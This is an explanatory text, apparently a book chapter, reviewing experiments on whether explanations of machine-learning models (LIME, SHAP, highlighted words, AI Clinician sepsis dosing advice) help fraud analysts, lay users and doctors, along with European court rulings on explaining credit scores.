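Jesus and colleagues tested whether explanations helped three professional fraud analysts. The analysts had experience that the earlier participants lacked, and their job is to decide whether a payment is fraudulent rather than to predict a model's output. They worked with an online retailer's fraud model, which automatically approves low-risk payments, declines high-risk ones and leaves uncertain cases to people.

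The model was a random forest, not a neural network. A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees. Each explanation used plain language to show the six features with the largest scores. Red marked features that pushed the model's score towards fraud, and green marked those that pushed it towards a legitimate payment.

The analysts reviewed 1,300 past payments with known outcomes, half of them fraudulent. For the first 200, they saw only the payment data. For the next 200, they also saw the model's risk score. They then reviewed 300 payments with each of three explanation methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter.

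With the data alone, the analysts were right 62% of the time and took about 60 seconds per payment. Adding the risk score cut the time to 45 seconds, but accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as guessing. With explanations, accuracy rose to between 57% and 60%, but the gain over the risk score alone was not statistically significant. The analysts were still faster than with the data alone.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with the same retailer, model and analysts, but made it more like the real job. About 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the cases that analysts normally review, and analysts could also pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague. They reviewed 500 payments in each condition. Two new conditions had useless explanations. One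 listed features chosen at random, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address.

The researchers also replaced accuracy with a measure of money, because approving a fraudulent payment costs the retailer more than blocking a legitimate one. They estimated that a blocked customer has a 50% chance of abandoning the purchase and a 10% chance of never returning, and that a customer's future purchases are worth three times the current payment. Blocking a legitimate \$100 payment therefore costs \$50 + \$30 = \$80 on average. They set the cost of approving a fraudulent \$100 payment at \$300. Their measure, percent dollar regret, compares the losses with what the retailer would have earned from perfect decisions:

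$$\text{regret} = \frac{0.8B + 3A}{4L}$$

$B$ is the total value of the legitimate payments that analysts blocked, $A$ is the total value of the fraudulent payments they approved, and $L$ is the total value of all legitimate payments. Multiplying by 4 includes the value of each legitimate payment once for the payment itself and three times for future purchases.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Seconds per payment, 2024 | Regret, 2024 |
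|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and risk score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With random features | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant details | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

This time, the risk score raised accuracy by nearly six percentage points. Regret hardly changed, because the analysts improved mainly by blocking fewer legitimate payments, a mistake that costs less than approving a fraudulent one. They were also 28 seconds faster per payment. The times include a ten-minute penalty for each payment sent to a senior colleague. The share of such payments fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, which alone would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds.

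None of the real explanations significantly improved regret, accuracy or the number of payments sent to a senior colleague, compared with the risk score alone. SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by about 14. The useless explanations led to similar decisions.

Explanations did make the analysts feel more certain. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning Methods* (2023), a longer version of the paper, analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the risk score alone and 36% with LIME, even though LIME had the highest regret in the table. They were less confident with the random and irrelevant explanations, so they could apparently tell these from good ones, but this didn't improve their decisions.

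### Why the second experiment reversed the first

Several things changed at once, so it is impossible to say exactly how much each mattered. The share of fraud probably had a large effect. In the first experiment, half the payments were fraudulent, far more than the analysts were used to, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest this could have made the analysts' decisions worse. In the second, an analyst who approved every payment would have been right about 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than any in the table. Accuracy was therefore a poor measure of success, and when the researchers measured results in money, neither the risk score nor the explanations made a clear difference.

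Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier benefit as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not significant when they compared explanations with the risk score alone.

The second experiment doesn't prove that feature scores are useless for fraud detection. Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent payments, too few to detect modest effects. Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the risk score and about 40% with the real explanations, but a drop of that size could be chance. The conditions came in a fixed order, with SHAP first among the explanations and the useless ones last, so the analysts may have learned to skip explanations before they reached the useless ones. They also received no feedback that might have taught them when an explanation was worth following.

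In interviews afterwards, one analyst said the explanations could point to parts of the data worth checking. Another stopped using them when they made no sense, and so worked faster. A third read them carefully and double-checked them. The analysts wanted to know how reliable similar explanations had been in the past and whether the highlighted features matched the reasons their team normally used, but feature scores don't show either.

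The exact times and error rates measured with a random forest may not apply to a neural network. But the analysts saw only six named features with colours, not the trees themselves, and LIME or SHAP can produce the same display for a network. Analysts would still have difficulty combining such a list with a risk score and a screen full of data. The explanations could be worse for a network, because SHAP has an efficient method for trees but usually has to approximate the scores for networks.

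### Using a model that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or scorecards that add up points. She points out that a perfectly faithful explanation of a black box would be equivalent to the model itself, making the original unnecessary. If the explanation is simpler than the model, a reviewer may not know which cases it gets wrong.

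In the two-sign example, Model A could be written as one readable rule that sets the risk at 0.9 if the device and the address are both new, and at 0.1 otherwise. An analyst could see at once what removing either sign would do.

Rudin considers it largely a myth that readable models are less accurate on tables whose columns already have clear meanings. One of Rudin's examples is a model that uses three short rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial scoring system that American courts have used. Rudin's group also submitted a readable model to a 2018 competition on explaining loan decisions, run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The model performed about as well as the group's best black-box alternatives.

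Jesus and colleagues are less optimistic, writing that simple models are generally much less accurate than neural networks or large collections of trees. They treat credit scoring as one of the few areas where people insist on simplicity anyway. The objection is stronger for inputs such as heart traces or photographs. A short rule about sample 137 of a heartbeat would mean nothing to a cardiologist, so the model first has to find larger units that people recognise. Rudin accepts that this is harder and has worked on image networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. These networks show reviewers which parts matched, but reviewers still have to work out what the parts have in common.

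Even a readable model can be hard to follow when it has hundreds of rules. Retailers also have a reason to keep fraud rules secret, because a criminal who read them would know how to avoid a high score.

### What a refused customer can ask for

Someone refused credit usually can't inspect the model or rerun it. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's highest court clarified this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22.

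A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which did not adequately explain the assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which personal data it used and how (summarized in the court's *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The customer must also be able to challenge the decision.

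The explanation has to be intelligible and concern the individual case. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, nor is a full description of every step, as the lawyer Thomas Helbing notes in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell customers to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

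Feature scores alone don't show how changing a customer's data would affect the decision. Model A and Model B would give two refused customers identical lists, although removing one sign would clear the first customer almost completely and leave the second at a risk of 0.5. The company could find this out by running its model on the changed data. It would then have to decide which changes to report, since a customer could correct a wrong address but couldn't change their age.

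According to *Explaining Credit Scores*, an expert in the Austrian proceedings had proposed much more detailed disclosure, including the value of each feature, how the features produced the score, and a list of other consumers the company had scored by the same rules. The list could help a customer spot inconsistent treatment, but it would contain information about other people. The Court held that a company that objects on grounds of trade secrecy or other people's data must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

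German courts have since applied these principles to SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden found that SCHUFA had not adequately explained the factors and weights behind a score of 85.96% for someone whose loan application failed.

On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, sent four other SCHUFA cases back to a court in Dresden for a new hearing, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a letter from one of these cases, in which SCHUFA listed every score it had sent to other companies about one man over the previous year, with risk ratings for different types of data. In responses to the same bank, his estimated probability of meeting his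 obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter gave no reason for the difference.

The Federal Court of Justice required an intelligible explanation and made it easier for consumers to prove that a score had influenced a refusal, since a rejection soon after SCHUFA sent the score can be enough evidence. SCHUFA also can't refuse to explain how it weighs each type of data just by claiming that everything is a trade secret, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026). The Dresden court still has to decide how much detail SCHUFA must give. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) notes that SCHUFA is already replacing the model behind the disputed scores.

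## Text classification explained by highlighted words

A text classifier sorts documents into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. A feature attribution for one of its decisions usually appears as a set of highlighted words. Highlighted words are easier to read than a highlighted section of a heart trace, because anyone who knows the language knows what the words mean. But like other feature attributions, the highlighting doesn't show how the classifier combined the words.

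Two toy classifiers score the review "Funny, not dull". A positive score means the review is classed as favourable, and a negative score means unfavourable. Classifier A adds 1 for "funny" and subtracts 1 for "dull", but reverses the sign of either word when "not" comes just before it. Classifier B adds 1 for "funny" and 1 for "not", wherever they appear, and ignores "dull".

| Review | Classifier A | Classifier B |
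|---|---|---|
| Funny, not dull | +2 | +2 |
| Dull, not funny | −2 | +2 |

For the first review, both classifiers have the same Shapley values: +1 for "funny", +1 for "not" and 0 for "dull". In Classifier A, "dull" lowers the output by 1 when "not" is absent and raises it by 1 when "not" is present, so its average effect is zero. A reader who sees "funny" and "not" highlighted might well assume that the classifier handled the negation. Classifier B didn't, and it would classify "Dull, not funny" as favourable.

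Real classifiers also learn odd associations. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) describes one that treated "quentin" and "clint" as signs of a favourable review because of the reviews in its training data. Nguyen also trained a neural network that misclassified a review of a Steve Martin comedy as favourable. The reviewer praises Martin's past work and its many laughs, then adds, "you won't find any of them here". The highlighted words included "funniest" and "hilarious", so someone who skimmed them would probably agree with the network. A reader of the whole review could see that the classification reflected the praise but not the sentence that took it back.

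### Guessing the output from the highlights

Nguyen asked 445 online workers to guess the network's output for film reviews, even when that output was wrong. Each review had 10 or 20 words highlighted. The workers guessed correctly 52% of the time when those words were random and 80% to 87% of the time when explanation methods chose them. They also did somewhat better on reviews whose highlights scored well on the deletion test of faithfulness, although the correlations were only 0.15 to 0.37.

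These results are weaker evidence of understanding than they appear, because the real methods had chosen words that supported the output people were trying to guess. Anyone who sees "brilliant" and "terrific" highlighted can answer "favourable" without learning anything about the network. This problem, known as leakage, is even more obvious when the explanation includes the model's predicted probability, as LIME's often does. A high score then shows that people can read the explanation, but not that they could predict what the model would do with another review.

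### Five methods without the shortcuts

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed an experiment to rule out leakage and several other shortcuts. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, and the results cover 39 tests and 2,166 responses. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than \$50,000 a year.

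The students saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME listed up to five words or columns with their scores.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as a word whose presence almost guarantees the same output.
- Decision Boundary changed the input step by step until the output flipped.
- Prototype showed a similar known case, using a network designed to classify by such comparisons.
- Composite combined the other four.

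In the forward simulation test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. They never saw explanations of the cases they had to predict, so the explanations could not reveal the answers.

In the counterfactual simulation test, students saw a case, the network's output for it and an altered version of the case, then predicted the output for the altered version. They then tried again with an explanation of the original output. Half the alterations changed the output, so a student who always assumed it stayed the same would score 50%.

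Hase and Bansal also balanced the cases so that the network was right on half of them. Students who gave their own judgment of each review would therefore match the network only half the time. The students had to answer every question, so a method could not look good just because its users skipped the hard ones.

The table shows how much students' accuracy changed, in percentage points, once they had explanations. The text and tabular columns combine both tests, and the other two columns combine both kinds of data. Bold marks statistically significant changes.

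| | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

No method clearly helped with text. LIME helped with the tabular data, and Prototype helped in the counterfactual test. These two results should be treated with caution, because about one of the 20 comparisons would be significant by chance even if none of the methods worked. The margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could have missed moderate benefits. No group repeated the tests without explanations, so practice may account for some of the gains.

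The network classified one review sentence, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", as favourable. In the altered version, "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid". The output changed to unfavourable, but participants who had seen an explanation predicted this in only 7 of 13 responses. Anchor's rule required the word "bittersweet", so the rule no longer applied. LIME gave all three replaced words tiny scores, which suggested that changing them would hardly matter. It could not score "devoid" because the word wasn't in the original sentence.

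Explanations worked better for "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the network also classified as positive. The altered version kept "funny moment" and replaced "sucks" with "bothers". LIME had given "funny" and "moment" positive scores that outweighed the negative score for "sucks", so a reader could infer that the output would stay the same. With LIME or Prototype, 5 of 6 responses were correct, up from 3 of 6.

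This experiment used older explanation methods and a network that is small by current standards, but the controls are still useful for testing newer methods.

### Measuring how much an explanation gives away

Keeping explained cases separate from test cases prevents leakage, but people must then remember what they learned, which some of the students found hard. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that lets people see an explanation of the case they are predicting. They developed it for explanations written in sentences, but the same idea could apply to highlighted words.

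The measure uses a simulator, a person or a model that tries to predict the output. The simulator makes three attempts: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If it succeeds from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The gain $g$ from an explanation is 1 if it turns a wrong prediction from the input into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The measure averages the gains separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then takes the midpoint:

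$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar g_{\text{leaking}} + \bar g_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 30 points on their cases, while the other 20 lower it by 10 points. The overall gain is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 10 = 22 points, but the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is (30 − 10)/2 = 10.

The adjustment can change which explanations look best. Hase and colleagues used a language model as the simulator on a set of multiple-choice questions. The simulator predicted 92.3% of one system's answers when given that system's explanations, and 90.1% of people's answers when given explanations written by people. After the adjustment, the system's explanations scored −1.3 and the human-written ones scored 14.7.

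Leakage isn't always a fault, since a good reason for an answer often makes the answer obvious. About 85% of the human explanations for these questions leaked. On a second dataset about 97% did, so the remaining 3% determined half the score. The simulator was also an imperfect substitute for people. When three of the researchers did the same task on 600 cases, their case-by-case gains had a correlation of only 0.29 with the simulator's.

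Hase and colleagues also asked online workers to rate the explanations. The ratings were only weakly related to the adjusted gains. The best indicator of a high rating was whether the simulator could predict the answer from the explanation alone.

### Preferred explanations

In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues asked 455 people to compare pairs of explanations and choose the better one, collecting 4,970 responses. The explanations concerned images, tweets, spoken words and heart traces. Explanation by example, which shows the most similar cases from the training data, was the favourite for everything except text. People chose it in 89.6% of its comparisons for images, 70.9% for spoken words and 84.8% for heart traces. When the task was classifying tweets as positive or negative, people chose LIME's highlighted words in 70.4% of their comparisons and examples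 in 43.7% of theirs.

The similar tweets often seemed unrelated to the tweet in question, which may explain the exception. LIME's highlights usually matched people's sense of which words were positive or negative.

Nobody in this study had to predict what a network would do, so the study could not measure understanding. Jeyakumar and colleagues warn that the results do not make any method inherently superior. People may also reject an accurate explanation because it looks implausible. Some of the heatmaps highlighted flat stretches of a heart trace instead of the spikes, or silence in a recording instead of speech, but these heatmaps may still be faithful to the network. Hase and Bansal's students gave LIME the highest average rating of the five methods on text, yet it raised their accuracy there by only one point.

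*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) compared highlights made by people with highlights made by machines. The 136 participants judged whether an AI system had correctly answered each of eight questions about short passages. Four of the answers were wrong. Depending on their group, participants saw highlights from one of two machine methods, highlights from other people, the answer marked in the passage, one of several written explanations, or no explanation at all. The researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI.

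Participants found the human highlights more helpful than the machine ones, rating them 1.2 points higher on a five-point scale than those from integrated gradients. Yet participants were right 72% of the time with human highlights, 81% with integrated gradients and 79% with no highlights. These differences were not statistically significant. The human highlights came from people explaining their own answers, so they could not have been faithful explanations of any network's decisions.

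Across all groups, participants accepted 95% of the correct answers and 48% of the wrong ones. Those who trusted the AI more tended to perform worse (a correlation of −0.38). Satisfaction and perceived helpfulness also correlated negatively with performance. Half the answers were wrong, which gave suspicious participants an advantage, so the pattern might differ with a more reliable system. But it fits the researchers' concern that convincing explanations encourage people to accept wrong answers. The researchers also suggest that people judge highlights by whether they would have marked the same words themselves.

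### When an explanation adds information

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) offer a way to work out in advance whether explanations could improve people's decisions. They start with an ideal reader who knows how every feature of a text relates to the right answer. An explanation calculated from the text and the classifier's output can't improve this reader's decisions, because the reader could already work out everything in it from those two things.

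Real readers miss things, so an explanation can help by drawing attention to what they missed. To estimate how much it could add, the researchers first collect people's decisions without explanations. They then calculate how well an ideal decision-maker could do with those decisions alone, and how well with the explanations as well:

$$\text{added value} = R(\text{unaided decisions} + \text{explanations}) - R(\text{unaided decisions})$$

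Here $R$ is the best average score anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. If people already judge a task almost perfectly, an explanation can improve their score only slightly. If they are close to guessing, an explanation that carries relevant information could help a great deal, though people may not use that information.

Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible improvement over guessing. In the other, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive, which they could already do well, and the explanations added almost no information beyond their own decisions.

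Highlighted words raised people's accuracy at spotting fake reviews by 10 percentage points, and similar examples raised it by 8. For the positive and negative reviews, the effects of four kinds of explanation ranged from −2 to +1 points.

Randomly highlighted words also raised people's accuracy at spotting fake reviews, by 7 points. The margins of error for the real and random highlights overlap, so most of the benefit may not have depended on which words the classifier used. The highlighting might have made people read more carefully, for instance. And because people were judging the reviews rather than predicting the classifier's outputs, their higher accuracy does not show that they understood the classifier.

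### Tests with language models in 2026

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) ran forward simulation tests with language models in place of people. The models had to predict the outputs of several text classifiers, with explanations that included highlighted words. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the classifiers were wrong in half the cases.

The explanations made little difference, apparently because the language models mostly classified the texts themselves. On one set of film reviews, they gave the true label almost every time, even though the classifier's output was often different. On several other datasets, a model given only the category names, without examples or explanations, matched more than 70% of the classifier's outputs. It must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. The clearest gains were on texts with easily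 confused labels, such as anger and annoyance. This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' account, since those texts were the hardest for the language models to classify unaided.

Poché and colleagues then replaced the category names with labels such as "Class 1" so that the models could not answer from their own knowledge alone. This brought leakage back. The most successful "explanation" named the hidden category, for example by pairing "Class 0" with "surgeon". It beat every real method of its kind, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

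Highlighting is harder to interpret when the model being explained is a language model that writes its answer word by word. Each new word depends on the prompt and the words already written, so a reviewer might want to know what influenced a single word or what influenced the whole answer. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) shows that integrated gradients can produce different heatmaps for the same prompt and answer, depending on which question it is used to answer.

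Longer highlights may be more useful. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tested whether explanations helped the language model GPT-5-mini predict how other models would answer altered questions. Lists of important words barely helped and sometimes made its predictions worse, often because the words lacked context. Of the attributions tested, whole sentences helped most. A sentence keeps a word such as "not" with the word it negates, though a reader still has to guess whether the model connected the two.

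## Treatment recommendations reviewed by doctors

The retailer in the fraud experiments knew which past payments had been fraudulent, but the best treatment decision often remains unknown. After a doctor in intensive care chooses how much of a drug to give over the next few hours, nobody can be sure whether a different dose would have worked better.

Much of the research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Blood pressure can fall dangerously low, and doctors raise it with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Far too much or too little of either can be fatal, and the best dose for an individual patient is unknown.

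### From a patient's record to a dose

The best-known system for recommending these doses is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that lead to a later reward, in this case the patient's survival for 90 days.

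The AI Clinician is not a neural network. It learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, which the researchers split into four-hour blocks. A program sorted the blocks into 750 groups, called states, so that patients in the same state had similar vital signs and laboratory results. It then counted which states patients moved to after each dose. In simplified form, the value of dose $a$ in state $s$ is

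$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the share of patients who moved to state $s'$ after that dose, and $V(s')$ is the estimated chance of survival from that state. The system recommends the dose with the highest value.

Suppose 200 patients in one state received a low dose. Of these, 60% moved to a stable state with a 90% chance of survival, and 40% moved to a worse state with a 50% chance. The value of the low dose is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Another ten patients received a high dose and eight of them stabilised, which gives a value of 0.82. The system would recommend the high dose based on ten patients. If two of the eight had got worse instead, the doses would have tied.

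To limit this problem, the AI Clinician recommends only doses that doctors gave fairly often. According to Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended dose in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% or fewer had received it in the other 237.

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, used a neural network instead of a table of states. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, the network takes in a patient's measurements and estimates a value for each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, with five levels of each. An explanation of either system could show which measurements led to a recommendation, but not whether the estimated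 values were right.

### The outcome of the dose not given

A patient's record shows what happened after the dose they received, but not what a different dose would have done. Comparing patients who received different doses is a poor substitute, because doctors choose doses based on each patient's condition. If the sickest patients get the most vasopressor, high doses will be associated with more deaths even if the drug helps.

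*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that end-of-life care can also distort the records. When a family decides to stop aggressive treatment, the record shows a very sick patient receiving little of it. A model that copied this pattern could recommend too little treatment for patients who might recover.

Researchers who want to score a treatment policy, meaning a rule for choosing doses, usually have only these records. A common method gives the most weight to patients whose doctors made the same choices the policy would have made. Critics of the AI Clinician found that a policy of never giving either drug usually scored better than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the method had scored that policy only on the healthiest patients, since the others had all received drugs. They argued that because the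 AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave, it did not benefit from the same bias. But they acknowledged that "little inference can be drawn" about which was right where a policy and the doctors differ, which is where the advice would change a patient's treatment.

*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) measures how much estimated survival depends on assumptions about the missing outcomes. It studies a public test environment built from the same hospital database, with 713 states and 25 doses. Only 2,238 of the 17,825 state-dose combinations, about 13%, appeared more than 20 times in the records, so the environment's designers had to make up results for the rest. If rare choices work as well as the average of the common ones, random dosing leads to 78% survival, the same as the doctors' own practice. If rare choices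 always lead to death, survival is 1% with random dosing and 42% with the doctors' practice.

Neither assumption is realistic. The truth is somewhere between them, but no one can tell where from the records. Alif and colleagues also compared pairs of policies that 20 methods had produced from simulated patient records. The methods all used tables of states rather than neural networks. Unless they assumed that rare choices had no hidden benefit, the researchers could be certain which policy was better in only 6.6% of the pairs where at least one policy sometimes made rare choices.

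### Eighty-six doctors prescribe with and without advice

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested how the AI Clinician's advice affected 86 intensive-care doctors. That is a large group for this field, since the 31 studies of explanations in clinical systems reviewed in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) typically involved fewer than 25 clinicians.

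Each doctor practised on four cases and then prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 12 more patients. For some patients, the doctor saw only the medical data. For others, the screen also showed the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare their prescriptions.

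The explanation listed the five measurements that came closest to the average for the group in which the program had placed the patient. The researchers reasoned that a recommendation fits best when the patient is typical of the group. But the list helps explain only why the program chose that group, not why the group should get a particular dose. For example, an ordinary potassium level could come first only because it matched the average. Several doctors said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible.

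| Added information | Average shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (mcg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses and explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts are measured against what doctors prescribed for the same patients without added information. They were statistically significant when doctors saw the AI's advice, with or without the explanation, but not when they saw other doctors' doses. Adding the explanation made no substantial difference. The advice alone may already have persuaded everyone who was open to it, or the explanation may have been too basic to persuade anyone else.

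Doctors gave the explanations low ratings for usefulness. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 1.97 among consultants and 2.22 among less senior doctors. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained advice, so a hospital that chose explanations by asking doctors which ones they found useful would learn little about how those explanations affected prescriptions.

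Other experiments have found that explanations do make advice more persuasive. In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (2022), Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues found that a forecast of a patient's diagnosis influenced healthcare workers more when it came with an explanation.

### Following advice is not the same as using it well

The shifts in the table count a change in either direction, so they measure influence but not agreement. Nagendran and colleagues measured agreement separately, as the distance between the doctor's dose and the AI's. A common alternative looks at how far someone moves towards the advice after seeing it:

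$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{initial dose}}{\text{advised dose} - \text{initial dose}}$$

A doctor who planned to give 100 ml of fluid per hour, saw a recommendation of 300 and settled on 200 would score 0.5 for moving halfway to the recommendation. The score measures only how much of the advice the doctor accepted, so it would be the same whether 300 ml would help the patient or cause fluid to build up in their lungs. Correct reliance means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, so measuring it requires some way to tell the two apart.

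In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) did this with doses so extreme that most specialists would consider them unsafe. They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin for a patient, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients and received safe advice for four and unsafe advice for two. The researchers invented all the advice themselves, without using a neural network or any other model.

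The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. The figure rises to 92% when it includes cases where they asked for a second opinion, which would probably have stopped the dose too. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse tried to persuade them to change their mind, and two junior doctors gave in and let an unsafe dose go ahead.

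The influence score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Average vasopressor doses shifted by 0.01 after safe advice and by 0.08 after unsafe advice, partly because the unsafe recommendations were further from what doctors had planned. In an experiment without known unsafe doses, researchers could have mistaken the larger shift for evidence that the advice was more useful.

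Each recommendation came with four explanations, which covered the most important measurements, the predicted effect on mortality, how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, and similar past cases. Nineteen of the doctors wore eye-tracking glasses that worked reliably. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, found that these doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations against 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The doctors fixated on the explanations 94 times on average with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group.

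The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at the explanations. Every doctor saw all four explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explanations helped anyone reject a dangerous dose. Doctors may have recognised the extreme doses from their own knowledge, which would help less with subtler mistakes.

People accept more incorrect recommendations in some other settings. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* tested a group of mostly nurses on short written cases. On average, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones, but they still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

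In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, clinicians decided whether COVID-19 patients needed to stay in hospital. They saw explanations from two post-hoc methods and from a Bayesian network, a readable model that links factors by probabilities. They followed the advice 86% of the time. According to a thesis by Orlowska on the same project, only half of the cases were classified correctly. On those figures, even if the clinicians followed all the correct advice, they also followed about 72% of the wrong advice.

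Seeing patient outcomes may not solve the problem. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians did a simplified task where they chose whether to give a treatment and then saw the outcome. They had difficulty learning from results that contradicted the AI's suggestions.

### Explanations in a doctor's own terms

Part of the trouble may be how explanations present their scores. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other staff mostly liked charts of Shapley values, the feature scores also used in fraud detection. But one clinician said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is", and others wanted the chart to include normal ranges. A doctor who knows what a high potassium level means for a patient may still not understand a potassium score of +0.3. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) found that medical students and members of the public often cared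 more about an explanation's format than its content, and tended to prefer text to charts.

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, went further and built medical knowledge into the scores. Their model is a neural network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The explanation gives scores to single facts, such as a blood glucose reading, and to pairs of facts. To calculate them, a program changes parts of the patient's record, runs the network on each version, and looks for the scores $\alpha$ that minimise

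$$\text{mismatch with the network}(\alpha) + \sum_k \lambda_k \times \text{violation of medical rule } k(\alpha)$$

Each $\lambda_k$ sets how strictly the program enforces a rule. In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had dropped from 6 units to 3, and their glucose after lunch had then risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original method scored this combination as a reason to give less insulin, which makes no medical sense. With the rules added, the method scored it as a reason to give more.

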